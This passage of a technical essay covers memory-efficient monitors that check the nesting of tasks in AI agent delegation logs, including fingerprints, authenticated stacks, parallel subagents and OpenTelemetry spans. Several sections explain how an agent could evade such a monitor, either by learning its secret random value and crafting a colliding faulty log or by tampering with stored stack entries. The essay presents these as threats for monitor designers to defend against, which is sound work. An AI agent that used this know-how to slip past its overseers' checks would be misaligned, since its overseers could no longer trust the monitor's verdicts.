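| 6 | -P: subtract 1 × 10 | 0 | -P: subtract 1 × 10 | 92 |

The correct log ends at zero. The faulty log leaves α³ − α², whose remainder is zero only if α is 0 or 1, so the monitor misses the fault for 2 of the 101 possible values of α. In general, the leftover is a polynomial in α of degree at most the nesting depth, and a nonzero polynomial of degree *d* has remainder zero for at most *d* values of α. If the log has *n* events and *p* is at least *n*², the monitor misses a fault with probability at most 1/*n*. It never raises a false alarm, because a well-nested log always ends at zero.

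Babu, Limaye and colleagues use such fingerprints in *Streaming algorithms for language recognition problems* (2011) to check a class of properties that covers logs in which all starts come before all ends. For a million events, their method needs about 120 bits of memory, whereas a stack for two kinds of task needs up to 500,000 bits.

A single fingerprint no longer works if tasks can start again after others have ended. Consider this log:

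+P +T -R +R -T -P

It contains two errors at depth 2, where -R closes a T and -T closes an R. Together they add 2α² − 3α² + 3α² − 2α² to the fingerprint, which is zero for every α.

### Splitting the log into blocks

The monitor has to keep tasks that start at the same depth in separate fingerprints so that errors don't cancel. *Recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model* (Magniez, Mathieu and Nayak, 2009) does this by splitting a log of *n* events into blocks of √*n* events. The monitor keeps an ordinary stack for the current block and a second stack of summaries for earlier blocks. Each summary contains a fingerprint and the number of tasks in it that are still open.

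1. If an end event belongs to a task that started in the current block, the monitor compares the labels and removes the task from the ordinary stack. It reports a mismatch at once.
2. If no task from the current block is open, the end event belongs to the newest summary. The monitor subtracts the event from that fingerprint and lowers the count by one. If there is no summary, the end event is one too many.
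3. When a summary's count reaches zero, its fingerprint must be zero as well. If it isn't, the monitor reports a violation. Otherwise it discards the summary.
4. At the end of a block, the monitor combines the tasks that are still on the ordinary stack into a new summary and empties that stack.

The tasks in a summary all started in the same block and are open inside one another, so each has a different depth. Errors in a summary therefore can't cancel for every α. With blocks of two events, the log with the two errors gives one summary for P and T and another for the second R. At event 5, -T closes the summary for R. This leaves a difference of α², so the monitor reports a violation unless α is zero.

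There are at most √*n* blocks, so the monitor stores at most √*n* summaries, each with a number of bits proportional to log *n*. The total memory is therefore at most proportional to √*n* log *n*, written O(√*n* log *n*). The monitor always accepts a well-nested log, and it wrongly accepts any other log with probability at most *n*^(−*c*), where *c* is a constant of at least 1 that determines the size of the prime.

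For a million events, √*n* log₂ *n* is about 20,000 bits, but this leaves out the constant factor. With *c* = 1, a fingerprint takes 40 bits and a count takes 10, so a thousand summaries take 50,000 bits. The stack for the current block adds at most 1,000 more if there are two kinds of task. The total is 6.4 kilobytes, compared with 125 kilobytes for a plain stack in the worst case. Lengthening the blocks to 8,000 events reduces the number of summaries to 125 and the total to about 14,600 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes. However, a plain stack takes less than that as long as fewer than 14,600 tasks are open.

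Magniez and colleagues assume that the monitor knows the length of the log in advance, though they say their algorithms can be adapted if it doesn't. They describe the algorithm for two kinds of task, but Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues (2010) point out in *Information Cost Tradeoffs for Augmented Index and Streaming Language Recognition* that it also works directly for any number of kinds.

### The price of an immediate alarm

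The block algorithm can report a fault long after it happens. With blocks of three events, the example logs produce the fingerprints in the table above. In the faulty log, the fault occurs at event 4, but the monitor checks the fingerprint only at event 6, when P ends. If P runs for another day, the alarm comes a day late. If the log stops after event 5, the monitor can't use the fingerprint to detect the fault, because an open task also makes it nonzero.

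A better algorithm can't avoid this delay. The reason is the index problem, a standard problem in the theory of communication. Alice has a string of *m* bits and sends a single message to Bob, who wants to know the bit at one position. She doesn't know which position, so her message needs a number of bits proportional to *m*, even if Bob may be wrong a third of the time. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that this bound still holds in the augmented version, where Bob already knows all the bits on one side of his position.

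Suppose a monitor raises every alarm immediately and gives the right verdict at each event with a probability of at least two thirds. Alice could turn her bits into start events, with +T for 0 and +R for 1, run the monitor on them and send Bob its memory content. Bob knows the bits after his position, so he can continue the log by ending those tasks correctly and then add the event -T. He reads the bit he wants as 1 if the monitor raises an alarm and as 0 otherwise. Since the memory content is Alice's message, it must have a number of bits proportional to *m*, the nesting depth, even if the monitor uses random numbers.

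A monitor that is allowed to report late has a second chance to detect a wrong guess by Bob. After his -T, the log can start a new T in place of the task he closed and restart the tasks he ended before it. If his guess was wrong, the list of open tasks now contains a T where Alice had an R. When all the tasks end in the order that fits Alice's list, an -R closes that T. In the log +P +T -R +R -T -P, for example, the monitor can detect a mismatch at event 3 and again at event 5.

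Magniez and colleagues construct a hard log by joining many such episodes and ending the remaining tasks only after the last one. The log has about √*n* episodes of about √*n* events each. The monitor can store each episode's list until Bob's guess arrives, which takes about √*n* bits, or it can wait for the second chance, which requires it to keep information about the guesses in all √*n* episodes. Combining the two approaches saves little memory. Magniez and colleagues prove that every one-pass monitor with an error probability of at most about 1/(*n* log *n*) needs memory proportional to at least √(*n* log *n*). The block algorithm matches this bound, up to a constant factor, when the blocks are slightly longer than √*n*.

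These savings don't extend to every rule that a stack monitor can check. Suppose each start event records whether the task received confidential data, and each end event records whether its result went to an outside party. The rule is that no task that received confidential data may have its result sent to an outside party. Babu and colleagues prove that a property of this form needs memory proportional to the length of the log in the worst case, even if the monitor uses random numbers and reports only at the end. The monitor has to test whether two sets have an element in common, which takes much more memory than using fingerprints to test whether two long lists are equal.

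### Reading a finished log again

An auditor can read a finished log more than once, but this saves little memory if every pass runs from beginning to end. Jain and Nayak (2014), in *The space complexity of recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model*, prove that a randomised monitor with *T* passes still needs memory proportional to at least √*n*/*T*. Chakrabarti and colleagues independently found the same trade-off for slightly smaller error probabilities. Ten passes therefore lower this bound by at most a factor of ten, and a monitor whose memory grows only like a power of log *n* would need almost √*n* passes.

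Jain and Nayak give a bound proportional to *n*/*T* for deterministic monitors. Babu and colleagues reach this bound with a simple method when all starts come before all ends. In each pass, the monitor stores one block from the first half of the log and compares it with the block at the same distance from the end.

A second pass in the opposite direction reduces memory much more. Magniez and colleagues give an algorithm that reads the log once forwards and once backwards and needs only O((log *n*)²) bits. It divides the log into blocks of two events, then groups these into blocks of four, eight, and so on. At the end of every block, it merges any two summaries that began in that block. This leaves at most about 2 log₂ *n* summaries at any time.

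Merging can put two tasks of the same depth into one fingerprint, so errors can cancel again. This happens on the forward pass through the log with the two errors, after the algorithm pads it with one more task to a length of eight:

+P +T -R +R -T -P +T -T

After event 4, the summary for P and T and the summary for the second R both lie in the first block of four, so the algorithm merges them. The two errors cancel, and the forward pass misses them. The backward pass treats end events as starts and start events as ends, so it reads -R at event 3 as the start of an R and +T at event 2 as the end of a T. Both events lie in the first block of four, so their summary closes before the algorithm can merge it, and the check reveals the mismatch. Magniez and colleagues prove that in every faulty log, at least one of the two passes checks some error before a merge can hide it, so the algorithm can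 miss a faulty log only if the choice of α is unlucky.

For a million events, the algorithm keeps up to 40 summaries of roughly 80 bits each, or about 400 bytes in total. Jain and Nayak object that existing infrastructure supports streams in only one direction. This is true of a live log, but a program can read an ordinary file backward. Still, most auditors can easily spare the 125 kilobytes that a plain stack needs, and the stack shows exactly where the first fault occurred.

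### Using identifiers and positions

A monitor can ignore the order of events if it only has to check that every task that started has also ended. It numbers the tasks and keeps a running sum, called a fingerprint, adding α^*i* for a random number α when task *i* starts and subtracting it when the task ends. If the fingerprint is zero at the end of the log, the tasks that started are almost certainly the same ones that ended. Babu and colleagues use this method to check how many edges leave each node of a graph when the edges arrive in any order. The method uses memory proportional to log *n*, however many tasks are open at once.

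Some systems identify tasks by long random strings instead of consecutive numbers. The monitor can then treat each identifier as a number and choose a random number α. Working modulo a prime, it multiplies together the values (α − identifier) for all start events, does the same for all end events, and compares the two products. With 128-bit identifiers and a prime just above 2^128, it stores α and the two products, each in 129 bits. The chance of error is at most the number of tasks divided by the prime.

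A fingerprint that ignores order gives the same result for both example logs, since they contain the same six events. It can't detect that T ended too early, or that an end event came before its start. A nonzero fingerprint means some task is missing a start or an end, but the monitor can't determine which one.

The monitor can recover the order if each end event also records its start event's position in the log. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that memory proportional to log *n* is then enough to check nesting. For example, the monitor can combine the kind, position and depth of each start event into one number and compare the starts and ends using a fingerprint that ignores order. It also checks that the start position recorded in each end event is earlier than the end event's own position.

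This works because starts and ends alternate at each depth. The first end at a given depth can only refer to the first start, since no other start has occurred there yet. The second end can't refer to the first start again without unbalancing the fingerprint, so it has to refer to the second, and so on. The monitor may still raise the alarm late. The method also shifts some of the memory use to the agent system, which has to remember where each open task started so it can write that position into the end event.

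### When the agent knows the random number

All these error bounds assume that the monitor chooses α independently of the log. Someone who knows α can construct a faulty log that passes. With *p* = 101 and α = 10, the weight for depth 5 is the same as for depth 1, because 10⁴ leaves the remainder 1. If the monitor uses blocks of five events, it therefore accepts this log:

+T +P +P +P +R -T -P -P -P -R

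The outermost task ends first, while the four tasks inside it are still open.

A larger prime makes such logs harder to find but doesn't rule them out. If each task is one of two kinds, there are 2⁴¹ possible lists of 41 tasks. That is more than the number of possible fingerprints if *p* is below 2 × 10¹², so at least two lists have the same fingerprint whatever α is. An agent that knew α and found such a pair could start the tasks on one list and end them as if they were the tasks on the other.

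The monitor should therefore draw a new α for each log and keep it where the agent can't read it. An agent with shell access might otherwise find it in a file or in the monitor's memory. If the agent has no access to α and the monitor's reactions don't reveal it, the bounds hold for every log, including one the agent designed to evade detection.

### Accepting logs that are almost correct

A monitor can also save memory by looking only for logs with many faults. *Streaming Property Testing of Visibly Pushdown Languages* (François, Magniez and colleagues, 2015) constructs a monitor that accepts every correct log and, with high probability, rejects every log that is far from correct. A log of *n* events is far from correct if repairing it takes more than ε*n* insertions and deletions, for a chosen fraction ε. The repair must insert or delete each start event together with its matching end event.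 The monitor may give either verdict on a log that is faulty but not far from correct.

This method works for every visibly pushdown property, including the rule about confidential data, and its memory grows only as a power of log *n*. But it suits a statistical check better than a rule that no task may break. Deleting four events repairs the faulty example log, so with ε at 1 percent, a log of a million events could contain 2,500 such faults and still pass.

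The memory bound is also too large to be useful at this size. Its factors include (log *n*)⁶, 1/ε⁴ and a term that grows very fast with the number of states in the stack machine. For a million events, an ε of 1 percent and a machine with a single state, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁶ bits, not counting its constant factor. The algorithm may use less memory in practice, but the bound gives no reason to prefer it to a stack.

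### Keeping the stack in untrusted storage

Sometimes a monitor has enough memory, but the agent can tamper with most of it. For example, the monitor may have plenty of disk space on the agent's machine but only a few protected bytes. It can then keep the stack on the disk and use the protected bytes to check that nobody has changed it. This is called memory checking, a field that Chakrabarti and colleagues trace to work by Blum and co-authors. Fischlin (1997) describes checkers for stacks and queues that evaluate a cipher or hash function only once per operation, so they need little enough computation to run on smart cards.

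*PACStack* (Liljestrand, Nyman and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to protect the call stack of ordinary programs. When a program calls a function, it stores the address where it should continue afterwards, and attackers can take over the program by overwriting that address. PACStack protects each address with a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with a secret key can compute. Each code also depends on the one before it, so the latest code authenticates the whole stack.

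A monitor for delegated tasks can work the same way. Let H be the function that computes the codes and *a*₀ a fixed starting value. The monitor keeps the key and the latest code in trusted memory and everything else in untrusted storage.

| Event | Calculation | Trusted code afterwards | Untrusted storage afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +P | a₁ = H(P, a₀) | a₁ | (P, a₀) |
| +T | a₂ = H(T, a₁) | a₂ | (P, a₀), (T, a₁) |
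| +R | a₃ = H(R, a₂) | a₃ | (P, a₀), (T, a₁), (R, a₂) |
| -R | check that H(R, a₂) = a₃ | a₂ | (P, a₀), (T, a₁) |

To add R, the monitor writes the label R and the current code *a*₂ to the disk, computes *a*₃ from them and keeps *a*₃ in place of *a*₂. To remove R, it reads the label and *a*₂ back from the disk and repeats the calculation. If the result is *a*₃, nobody has changed the entry, and *a*₂ becomes the trusted code again.

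In the faulty log, -T arrives at event 4. The monitor reads R from the disk, confirms it and reports the mismatch at once. If the agent replaced the stored R with a T to hide the violation, the monitor would miss the change only if H(T, *a*₂) equalled *a*₃, which for codes of *b* bits happens with probability 2^(−*b*). Restoring an old copy of the disk would also fail, because the trusted code matches only the current list of open tasks.

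PACStack stores each code in the unused bits of a memory address, and there are typically only 16 of them. An attacker who guesses a code therefore has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right, and a wrong guess normally crashes the program. But an attacker who can read the codes will find two equal ones after seeing 321 on average, and could then exchange one stack for another. PACStack prevents this by combining each code with a second pseudo-random value, so that equal codes no longer look equal. Liljestrand and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 3 percent.

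A monitor for agent logs can use 128-bit codes because it doesn't have to fit them into addresses. On average, it would generate about 2 × 10¹⁹ codes before two matched. The key and the latest code take 32 bytes of trusted memory, whatever the nesting depth. Total memory is larger than before, because each disk entry now needs a 16-byte code as well as its label, so this doesn't contradict the lower bound for immediate alarms.

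The monitor can use the codes to detect changes but not to undo them. If the agent deletes the file, the monitor detects this at the next end event but can no longer determine which tasks were open.

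## What must a monitor remember when subtasks run in parallel?

So far, tasks have run one at a time, so the newest open task always had to finish first. Codex, OpenClaw and Claude Code can also run several subagents side by side, and then siblings may finish in any order. Suppose P delegates both T and R, which run at the same time, and T finishes first:

+P +T +R -T -R -P

These are the same six events as in the faulty log, in the same order, but here nothing is wrong because P delegated R and both subtasks end before P does. A stack monitor still raises an alarm at event 4, where -T arrives while R is the newest entry.

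No monitor can do better on this log, because the events record each task's kind but not its parent, so a correct parallel run and a premature end look identical. The monitor could infer the parent from the order of the start events if the log were sequential, but in a parallel log the start events have to include it.

If every open task has a different label, a stack monitor always catches a parent that ends before its child. The child starts after the parent, so its entry lies above the parent's, and the parent's end doesn't match the top of the stack. But the monitor also requires siblings to end in the reverse of the order in which they started. Six parallel siblings can finish in 720 orders, and 719 of them cause a false alarm.

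### Two interleaved logs

A different single-stack machine wouldn't help either. Suppose two agents write to the same log, one starting and ending only tasks of kind T and the other only tasks of kind R. Each agent's own events are well-nested, but the two sequences may interleave in any way. The set of all such logs is not context-free.

To prove this, write *a* for +T, *b* for +R, *c* for -T and *d* for -R. Consider only the logs that match the pattern a\*b\*c\*d\*, meaning that all the *a*'s come first, then all the *b*'s, and so on. A finite-state monitor can check this pattern, and a stack machine can run that monitor alongside its own work without touching the stack. If the interleaved logs formed a context-free set, the ones that match the pattern would therefore form one too. In these logs, every T ends if there are as many *a*'s as *c*'s, and every R ends if there are as many *b*'s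 as *d*'s. They are the logs of the form

a^i b^j c^i d^j

The pumping lemma, a textbook result, shows that no set of this form is context-free. For every context-free set there is a length *p* such that any log in the set with at least *p* events contains two pieces, not both empty, within a stretch of at most *p* events. Repeating or deleting the two pieces together always gives another log in the set. In the log with *p* events in each of its four blocks, such a stretch touches at most two neighbouring blocks, so it never touches both the *a*'s and the *c*'s, or both the *b*'s and the *d*'s. Repeating the pieces makes at least one block longer but not its partner, so the new log is not in the set.

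A running monitor must also allow logs in which some tasks are still open. Such logs have at least as many *a*'s as *c*'s and at least as many *b*'s as *d*'s. The proof still works if we delete the pieces when they contain a start event and repeat them otherwise.

A monitor can check this property with two counters, one for the open tasks of each kind, just as it can for two reentrant locks. For up to a million open tasks of each kind, the counters take 40 bits in total, far less than a stack of that depth. A property that is not context-free can therefore need much less memory than a context-free one.

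If each agent delegates several kinds of task, the monitor needs one stack per agent, and every event has to identify the agent that caused it. The work per event stays small, but a machine with two stacks can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether any log can satisfy a rule written for such a machine.

### Results in the order requested

A parent may need its subtasks' results in the order it requested them, even if the subtasks finish in a different order. *Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension for coding agents that lets an agent delegate a batch of independent subtasks to other agents. The runtime returns the results in task order, whichever agent finishes first.

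To check this rule, a monitor needs a queue, which adds entries at one end and removes them at the other. The symbols -T and -R now stand for the return of a result. After +T +R, the queue contains T and R, and the next return must be -T. A stack would accept only -R, and one counter per kind would accept either.

A queue can hold as many different lists as a stack, so it needs as much memory. A single stack can't replace the queue, because the complete logs that match a\*b\*c\*d\* again have the form a^i b^j c^i d^j, and the same proof applies.

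Queues are easier to compress than stacks if the monitor may use random numbers and report late. In a queue, the *i*-th result must match the *i*-th request, so one fingerprint that weights both by α^*i* is enough for the whole log. If the agent system numbers its requests and includes the number in each result, the monitor needs only a counter for the next number due.

Spine also keeps part of its record well-nested. An agent can work on a subtask itself and mark where the subtask begins and ends, and each such subtask must finish before its parent. Spine reads these marks with an LR parser, like those that JavaMOP uses for grammars. A delegated subtask appears in the record as a single entry with its result. A stack is therefore enough to check this record, but the record doesn't show what the delegated agents did.

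### A table of open tasks

When parallel subtasks can themselves delegate, the practical solution is to give every task its own identifier and include the parent's identifier in every start event. The monitor keeps a table of both identifiers for each open task.

1. When task *x* starts with parent *y*, check that *x* is not in the table and that *y* is. Then add *x* with parent *y*. For a task without a parent, skip the check for *y*.
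2. When task *x* ends, check that it is in the table.
3. Look for an entry that has *x* as its parent. If there is one, *x* has ended before a task it delegated, which is a violation. Otherwise, remove the entry for *x*.

Let P, T and R have the identifiers 1, 2 and 3. In the table below, "3 (1)" means that task 3 is open and its parent is task 1.

| Event | If P delegated R | If T delegated R |
| --- | --- | --- |
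| +P | 1 | 1 |
| +T | 1, 2 (1) | 1, 2 (1) |
| +R | 1, 2 (1), 3 (1) | 1, 2 (1), 3 (2) |
| -T | 1, 3 (1) | violated |
| -R | 1 | violated |
| -P | empty | violated |

The two runs differ only in the parent of task 3, and storing that parent is enough for the monitor to give the right verdict on both. The monitor doesn't need to store what kind of task each one is. Step 3 searches the whole table, so for large tables it is faster to store the number of open subtasks with each entry.

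The monitor must add entries only for tasks that start. Xiang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent based on Codex tried 14 times to create a subagent, and the limit on open threads blocked three attempts. A monitor that treated every attempt as a start would keep three entries that no end event removes and raise a false alarm when the parent ended.

Cancellations are simpler to handle with a table than with a stack. In OpenClaw, cancelling a subagent also cancels all its descendants. The monitor can find them by following the parent identifiers and remove their entries in any order. If OpenClaw can't cancel every subagent when a user resets a conversation, it reports a failure, and the monitor has to keep the entries of those still running.

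### The minimum size of the table

Suppose *m* tasks are open and their identifiers come from a set of *N* possible ones. For any two different sets of *m* open tasks, some task *x* is in the first set but not in the second. If the next event is the end of *x*, it is correct after the first set and a fault after the second. The monitor therefore needs a different memory content for each set. There are (*N* choose *m*) sets, so it needs at least

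log₂ (N choose m) bits.

For 1,000 identifiers and ten open tasks, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of open tasks, and identifying one takes 78 bits. A plain list of ten 10-bit identifiers takes 100 bits. Most of the extra space stores the order of the list, which the monitor doesn't need. Ten entries have about 3.6 million possible orders, and storing one takes 22 bits.

This bound doesn't include the parents. If the monitor stores each parent as a position in the table instead of an identifier, the parents add only four bits per entry when ten tasks are open.

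The proof uses end events for tasks that are not open. If such events never occur and every end event also includes the parent's identifier, the monitor needs less memory. It stores only the tasks that have open subtasks, each with a count of those subtasks. If *x* has an entry when it ends, the property is violated. Otherwise the monitor subtracts one from the parent's count and removes the parent's entry when the count reaches zero. With Codex's default depth limit, only the main agent can delegate, so the monitor needs just one count.

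### What concurrency limits count

A limit on the number of open tasks also limits the size of the table. According to OpenAI, as of June 2026, Codex allows six open agent threads by default, regardless of the depth limit. If each entry holds two 128-bit identifiers (32 bytes), the table takes 6 × 32 = 192 bytes, or 224 bytes if it also includes the main session.

The setting, `agents.max_threads`, counts all open threads, including those that have completed their tasks, so there may be fewer open tasks than open threads. Users can ask Codex to close completed threads. agent-sh's *CDX-CFG-029*, a rule in a third-party configuration checker last verified in April 2026, treats the setting as incompatible with Codex's `multi_agent_v2` mode. A monitor for that mode needs a bound from another setting.

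OpenClaw limits each session separately. In October 2026, the default was five active children per session and a depth of five, which allows

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906

sessions at once, including the main one. At 32 bytes each, the table takes about 125 kilobytes. If end events include the parent and the monitor stores only sessions that have open children, there are at most 781 entries, which take about 13 kilobytes. Few users would ever run thousands of sessions at once, but a monitor that reserves its memory in advance has to plan for them.

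Users can raise the number of children to 20. The maximum is then 3,368,421 sessions, and the full table takes 108 megabytes.

A limit on running tasks doesn't bound the table, because a parent waiting for its child is still open but doesn't count as running. Waiting parents can therefore form an arbitrarily long chain. OpenClaw also has such a limit, with a default of eight running children per session, but the bound of 3,906 comes from its limits on active children and depth.

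| Setting | What it counts | Default | Bound on the table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, `agents.max_threads` | open threads, at all depths together | 6 | 192 bytes |
| OpenClaw, `maxChildrenPerAgent` | active children of one session | 5 | 125 kB at depth five |
| OpenClaw, `maxConcurrent` | running children of one session | 8 | none on its own |

### One small monitor for each pair of tasks

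The table is a special case of *parametric trace slicing*, a general method for monitoring events that carry data, which JavaMOP uses. The user writes a rule with variables. For each combination of values, the tool picks out the events that concern those values, and these events form a slice of the log. An ordinary monitor then checks each slice as if it were the whole log.

For the parent-child property, the variables are a parent *x* and a child *y*. A slice contains at most three types of event, and the monitor for it has three states:

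| State | *x* delegates *y* | *y* ends | *x* ends | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| idle | open | idle | idle | undecided |
| open | open | idle | violated | undecided |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

If P delegated R in the six-event log, the slices for (P, T) and (P, R) are both "delegate, child ends, parent ends", which is correct. If T delegated R, the slice for (T, R) is "delegate, parent ends, child ends", and its monitor reports a violation at the slice's second event. Idle pairs need no memory because idle is the starting state. The remaining pairs, one in the state *open* for each open subtask, are the entries of the table.

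The same method works for Codex's experimental feature for processing tables, which starts one worker per row. OpenAI requires each worker to report its result exactly once. A slice contains one worker's reports and exit, and its monitor only has to store whether that worker has reported. Even for a table with 10,000 rows, the monitor needs memory only for the workers currently running.

In trace slicing, every slice must satisfy the rule. *Quantified event automata* extend this by letting a rule use "there is" as well as "for every", as in "for every deployment, there is a reviewer who approved it before it started". They can also store values from earlier events and compare them with later ones.

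*Register automata* fix the amount of memory in advance. They have finitely many states and a fixed number of registers, each of which can hold one identifier. Unlike the register monitors that count, they can only test whether two identifiers are equal.

A register automaton with six registers can store the identifiers of up to six open tasks. If a seventh opens, at least one open task has no register. The automaton then can't distinguish the end of that task from the end of a task that never started, because neither identifier matches a register. A limit on the number of concurrent tasks therefore lets a register automaton with enough registers track them all, just as a limit on nesting depth lets a finite-state monitor track nested tasks.

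### When an entry can go

The monitor can safely delete an entry once that entry can no longer affect the verdict, whatever events follow. For the parent-child property, it can delete a task's entry once the task has ended with no open subtasks, provided that an ended task can't delegate new subtasks.

To check that no identifier occurs twice, the monitor has to store every identifier that has occurred, so its memory grows with the length of the log. If the agent system numbers its tasks consecutively, the monitor only needs to store the highest number so far.

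A monitor must also take care when deleting a task's state if the task's identifier can remain in use after the task ends. For example, an OpenClaw session can keep its identifier when a user resets it, so OpenClaw records the parent's identifier and revision with each new child. If the parent resets while OpenClaw is still creating the child, the child may start anyway, with the old revision in its record. The monitor has to store the revision as well as the identifier, or it would assign this child to the reset session.

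Entries can also stay in the table too long. AgentEnsemble's *OpenTelemetry Tracing Fidelity*, a design note for an agent framework, describes a table that links each running task to its trace. The framework has to remove a task's entry whether the task completes or fails. If it removed entries only on completion, each failed task would leave one behind, and in a long-running service the table would grow without limit. The bounds of 192 bytes and 125 kilobytes would no longer hold, because the table would contain tasks that the agent system no longer counts.

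A timeout can help a monitor decide when to delete an entry if the agent system enforces it. Codex stops workers for table rows after 1,800 seconds by default, so a monitor can delete a worker's entry shortly after that, even if no end event has arrived. In OpenClaw, a timeout of 0 means no timeout. Without an enforced timeout, an old entry may belong to a slow task that is still running, and deleting it could hide a violation.

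JavaMOP can often use the garbage collector to detect when an entry is no longer needed. Its variables usually stand for objects in a running Java program, and no later event can involve an object that has been collected. Detecting unneeded entries is harder with an agent's log, because an identifier there is only text, and nothing prevents it from appearing again.

### OpenTelemetry spans

OpenTelemetry's data format contains everything the table needs. Each span has an 8-byte identifier, a 16-byte trace identifier and at most one parent. Within a single trace, an entry with two span identifiers takes 16 bytes, half as much as in the calculations above.

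However, OpenTelemetry, like OpenTracing, doesn't require a parent span to outlast its children. Ending a span must not affect its child spans, which may still be running, and an ended span can still become the parent of a new one. In a 2019 GitHub discussion about whether ending a span should force its children to end, one commenter objected that in many valid programs, children finish after their parent.

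A monitor that applies the parent-child property to every span will therefore raise false alarms. OpenTelemetry helps somewhat by giving each span a kind that describes how it communicates. (These kinds are unrelated to the kinds of task in the example logs.) A `CLIENT` span describes a request whose sender waits for the response, so the property makes sense there. A `PRODUCER` span only initiates or schedules an operation, and often ends before the corresponding `CONSUMER` span ends, possibly even before it starts.

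This distinction is less useful for agents. An April 2026 copy of OpenTelemetry's conventions for agent spans recommends `CLIENT` for calls to remote agents and allows `INTERNAL` for agents in the same process. Neither kind shows whether a subagent runs in the background while its parent continues. Whoever sets up the monitor has to add this information, for example as a span attribute. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the conventions now have their own repository, so they may have changed since April.

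The conventions also define attributes for an agent's identifier and name and for the conversation, but none of these can replace the span identifier. The same agent may be working on two tasks at once, and both would then have the same agent identifier. A conversation identifier can be shared by even more tasks. According to Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, one of the existing thread tags in Drupal's AI module is identical for a parent and its subagents.

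A monitor can miss violations even when span identifiers are correct, if a span has the wrong parent. In AgentEnsemble, the event for a nested delegation records its depth but not the delegation that contains it, so the span's parent is the worker's task instead of the enclosing delegation. Suppose delegation B is nested in delegation A, and A ends while B is still open. This violates the rule that a child must end before its parent, but the monitor misses it because B isn't recorded as a child of A. The design note suggests adding the parent delegation's identifier to the event.

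How much the monitor has to store also depends on when it receives the spans. Tracing systems typically pass on a span only after it has ended. In Elixir Forum's *OpenTelemetry and timeouts*, a developer describes a case where a caller closes a connection early. The process handling the request terminates before it can end the child span, so only the root span appears in the trace. In *Specify fallback behaviour when Span.end() was not called due to an error*, svrnm (2021) describes a program that crashes before it ends the parent span. The tracing tool Jaeger then shows the children without a connection to their parent.

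A monitor that receives only ended spans can't keep a table of open tasks. It detects that a parent ended too early when a child's span arrives after the parent's, so it has to store the identifiers of ended spans for as long as another child might arrive. Its memory grows with the number of finished tasks, even if only a few are ever open at once. At 8 bytes per span, a million finished tasks take 8 megabytes. The monitor also can't raise an alarm until the child ends, which may be long after the parent does, and it misses the violation if the child never ends.

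The monitor can avoid these problems by running inside the agent's process, where OpenTelemetry's software can notify it at the start and end of each span. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* requires implementations to make the parent's identifiers available there too. The monitor can then delete each entry as soon as its task ends, so the memory it needs again depends only on the number of open tasks.

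## What can a monitor with too little memory still report?

Any fixed amount of memory is too small for some log. For example, a log may contain four levels of delegation when the monitor was built for three, or seven tasks when its table has room for six. The monitor can still report some violations after it runs out of memory, and which ones depends on what it keeps. Suppose again that tasks run one at a time and that every end event names the kind of an open task.

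### The newest entries or the oldest

A stack monitor with room for only two entries can keep the newest two and discard the oldest whenever a third task starts. If an end event arrives when no entries are left, the monitor has nothing to compare it with, so it accepts the event. Alternatively, the monitor can keep the oldest two entries and count the tasks above them. While the count is above zero, the monitor lowers it at each end event without checking the event's kind.

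| Correct log | Newest two | Oldest two + count | Faulty log | Newest two | Oldest two + count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +P | P | P + 0 | +P | P | P + 0 |
| +T | P, T | P, T + 0 | +T | P, T | P, T + 0 |
| +R | T, R | P, T + 1 | +R | T, R | P, T + 1 |
| -R | T | P, T + 0 | -T | violated | P, T + 0 |
| -T | none | P + 0 | -R | violated | violated |
| -P | none (unchecked) | none + 0 | -P | violated | violated |

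The monitor that keeps the newest entries detects the fault at event 4, because it still has R on top. The monitor that keeps the oldest entries treats -T as the end of the task it only counted. It detects the fault at event 5, when -R arrives and its newest stored entry is T, so it misses the fault if the log stops after event 4.

On the correct log, the monitor that keeps the newest entries has discarded P by the time P ends, so it must output *undecided* at -P. A full stack monitor also outputs *undecided*, since the agent might start another plan, but it can confirm that the log so far is well-nested. The smaller monitor can't, because it has no record of which tasks were open before the last event.

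Longer logs show what each design misses altogether.

| Log | First fault | Newest two | Oldest two + count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +P +T +R -T -R -P | event 4 | event 4 | event 5 |
| +P +T +R +T -R -T -T -P | event 5 | event 5 | never |
| +P +T +R +T -T -R -P -T | event 7 | never | event 7 |

A monitor that keeps only the newest two entries loses a task's entry when one of that task's grandchildren starts. It catches every wrong end event immediately as long as the newest open task has had no grandchildren. In the last log, T has had a grandchild, so the monitor can't detect that P ends too early.

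With the oldest two, the monitor catches a wrong end event at once if at most two tasks are open. It misses faults among deeper tasks if their kinds balance out, as in the second log. It can even miss the premature end of an outer task if another fault hides it:

+P +T +R -T +T -R -T -P

T ends at event 4 while R is open, then R ends at event 6 while a new T is open. The monitor counts both as ends of deeper tasks, and the last two events match its entries.

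For three kinds of task, the design that keeps the newest entries needs 14 states, one for each of the 13 possible lists of up to two entries and one for *violated*. An extra bit can record whether the monitor has ever discarded an entry, which lets it still confirm logs that never nested more than two tasks deep. The other design also needs a counter. If the counter overflows, the monitor can no longer determine when its two entries are on top again, and it has to let everything pass from then on.

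A monitor that keeps both pairs of entries and the depth catches all the faults in the second table immediately. It still misses some faults in the middle of a deep stack. For example, it misses the fault when a task at level three ends before its child at level four, if that child has already had grandchildren.

### Missed violations or false alarms

If a monitor can't check a rule exactly, it checks a different rule. An *over-approximation* allows every log the original rule allows and some others, so every log the monitor flags is a real violation, but it misses some violations. An *under-approximation* allows only some of the logs the original allows, so the monitor catches every violation but also flags some correct logs. Both designs with two entries over-approximate. The 41-state monitor for a depth of three under-approximates the nesting rule for unlimited depth, because it rejects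 every log with a fourth level.

Running one monitor of each type on the same log gives three possible results. If the 41-state monitor has raised no alarm, the log so far is correct. If the monitor that keeps the newest two entries has raised one, the log is faulty. If only the 41-state monitor has raised an alarm, the log may be correct or faulty.

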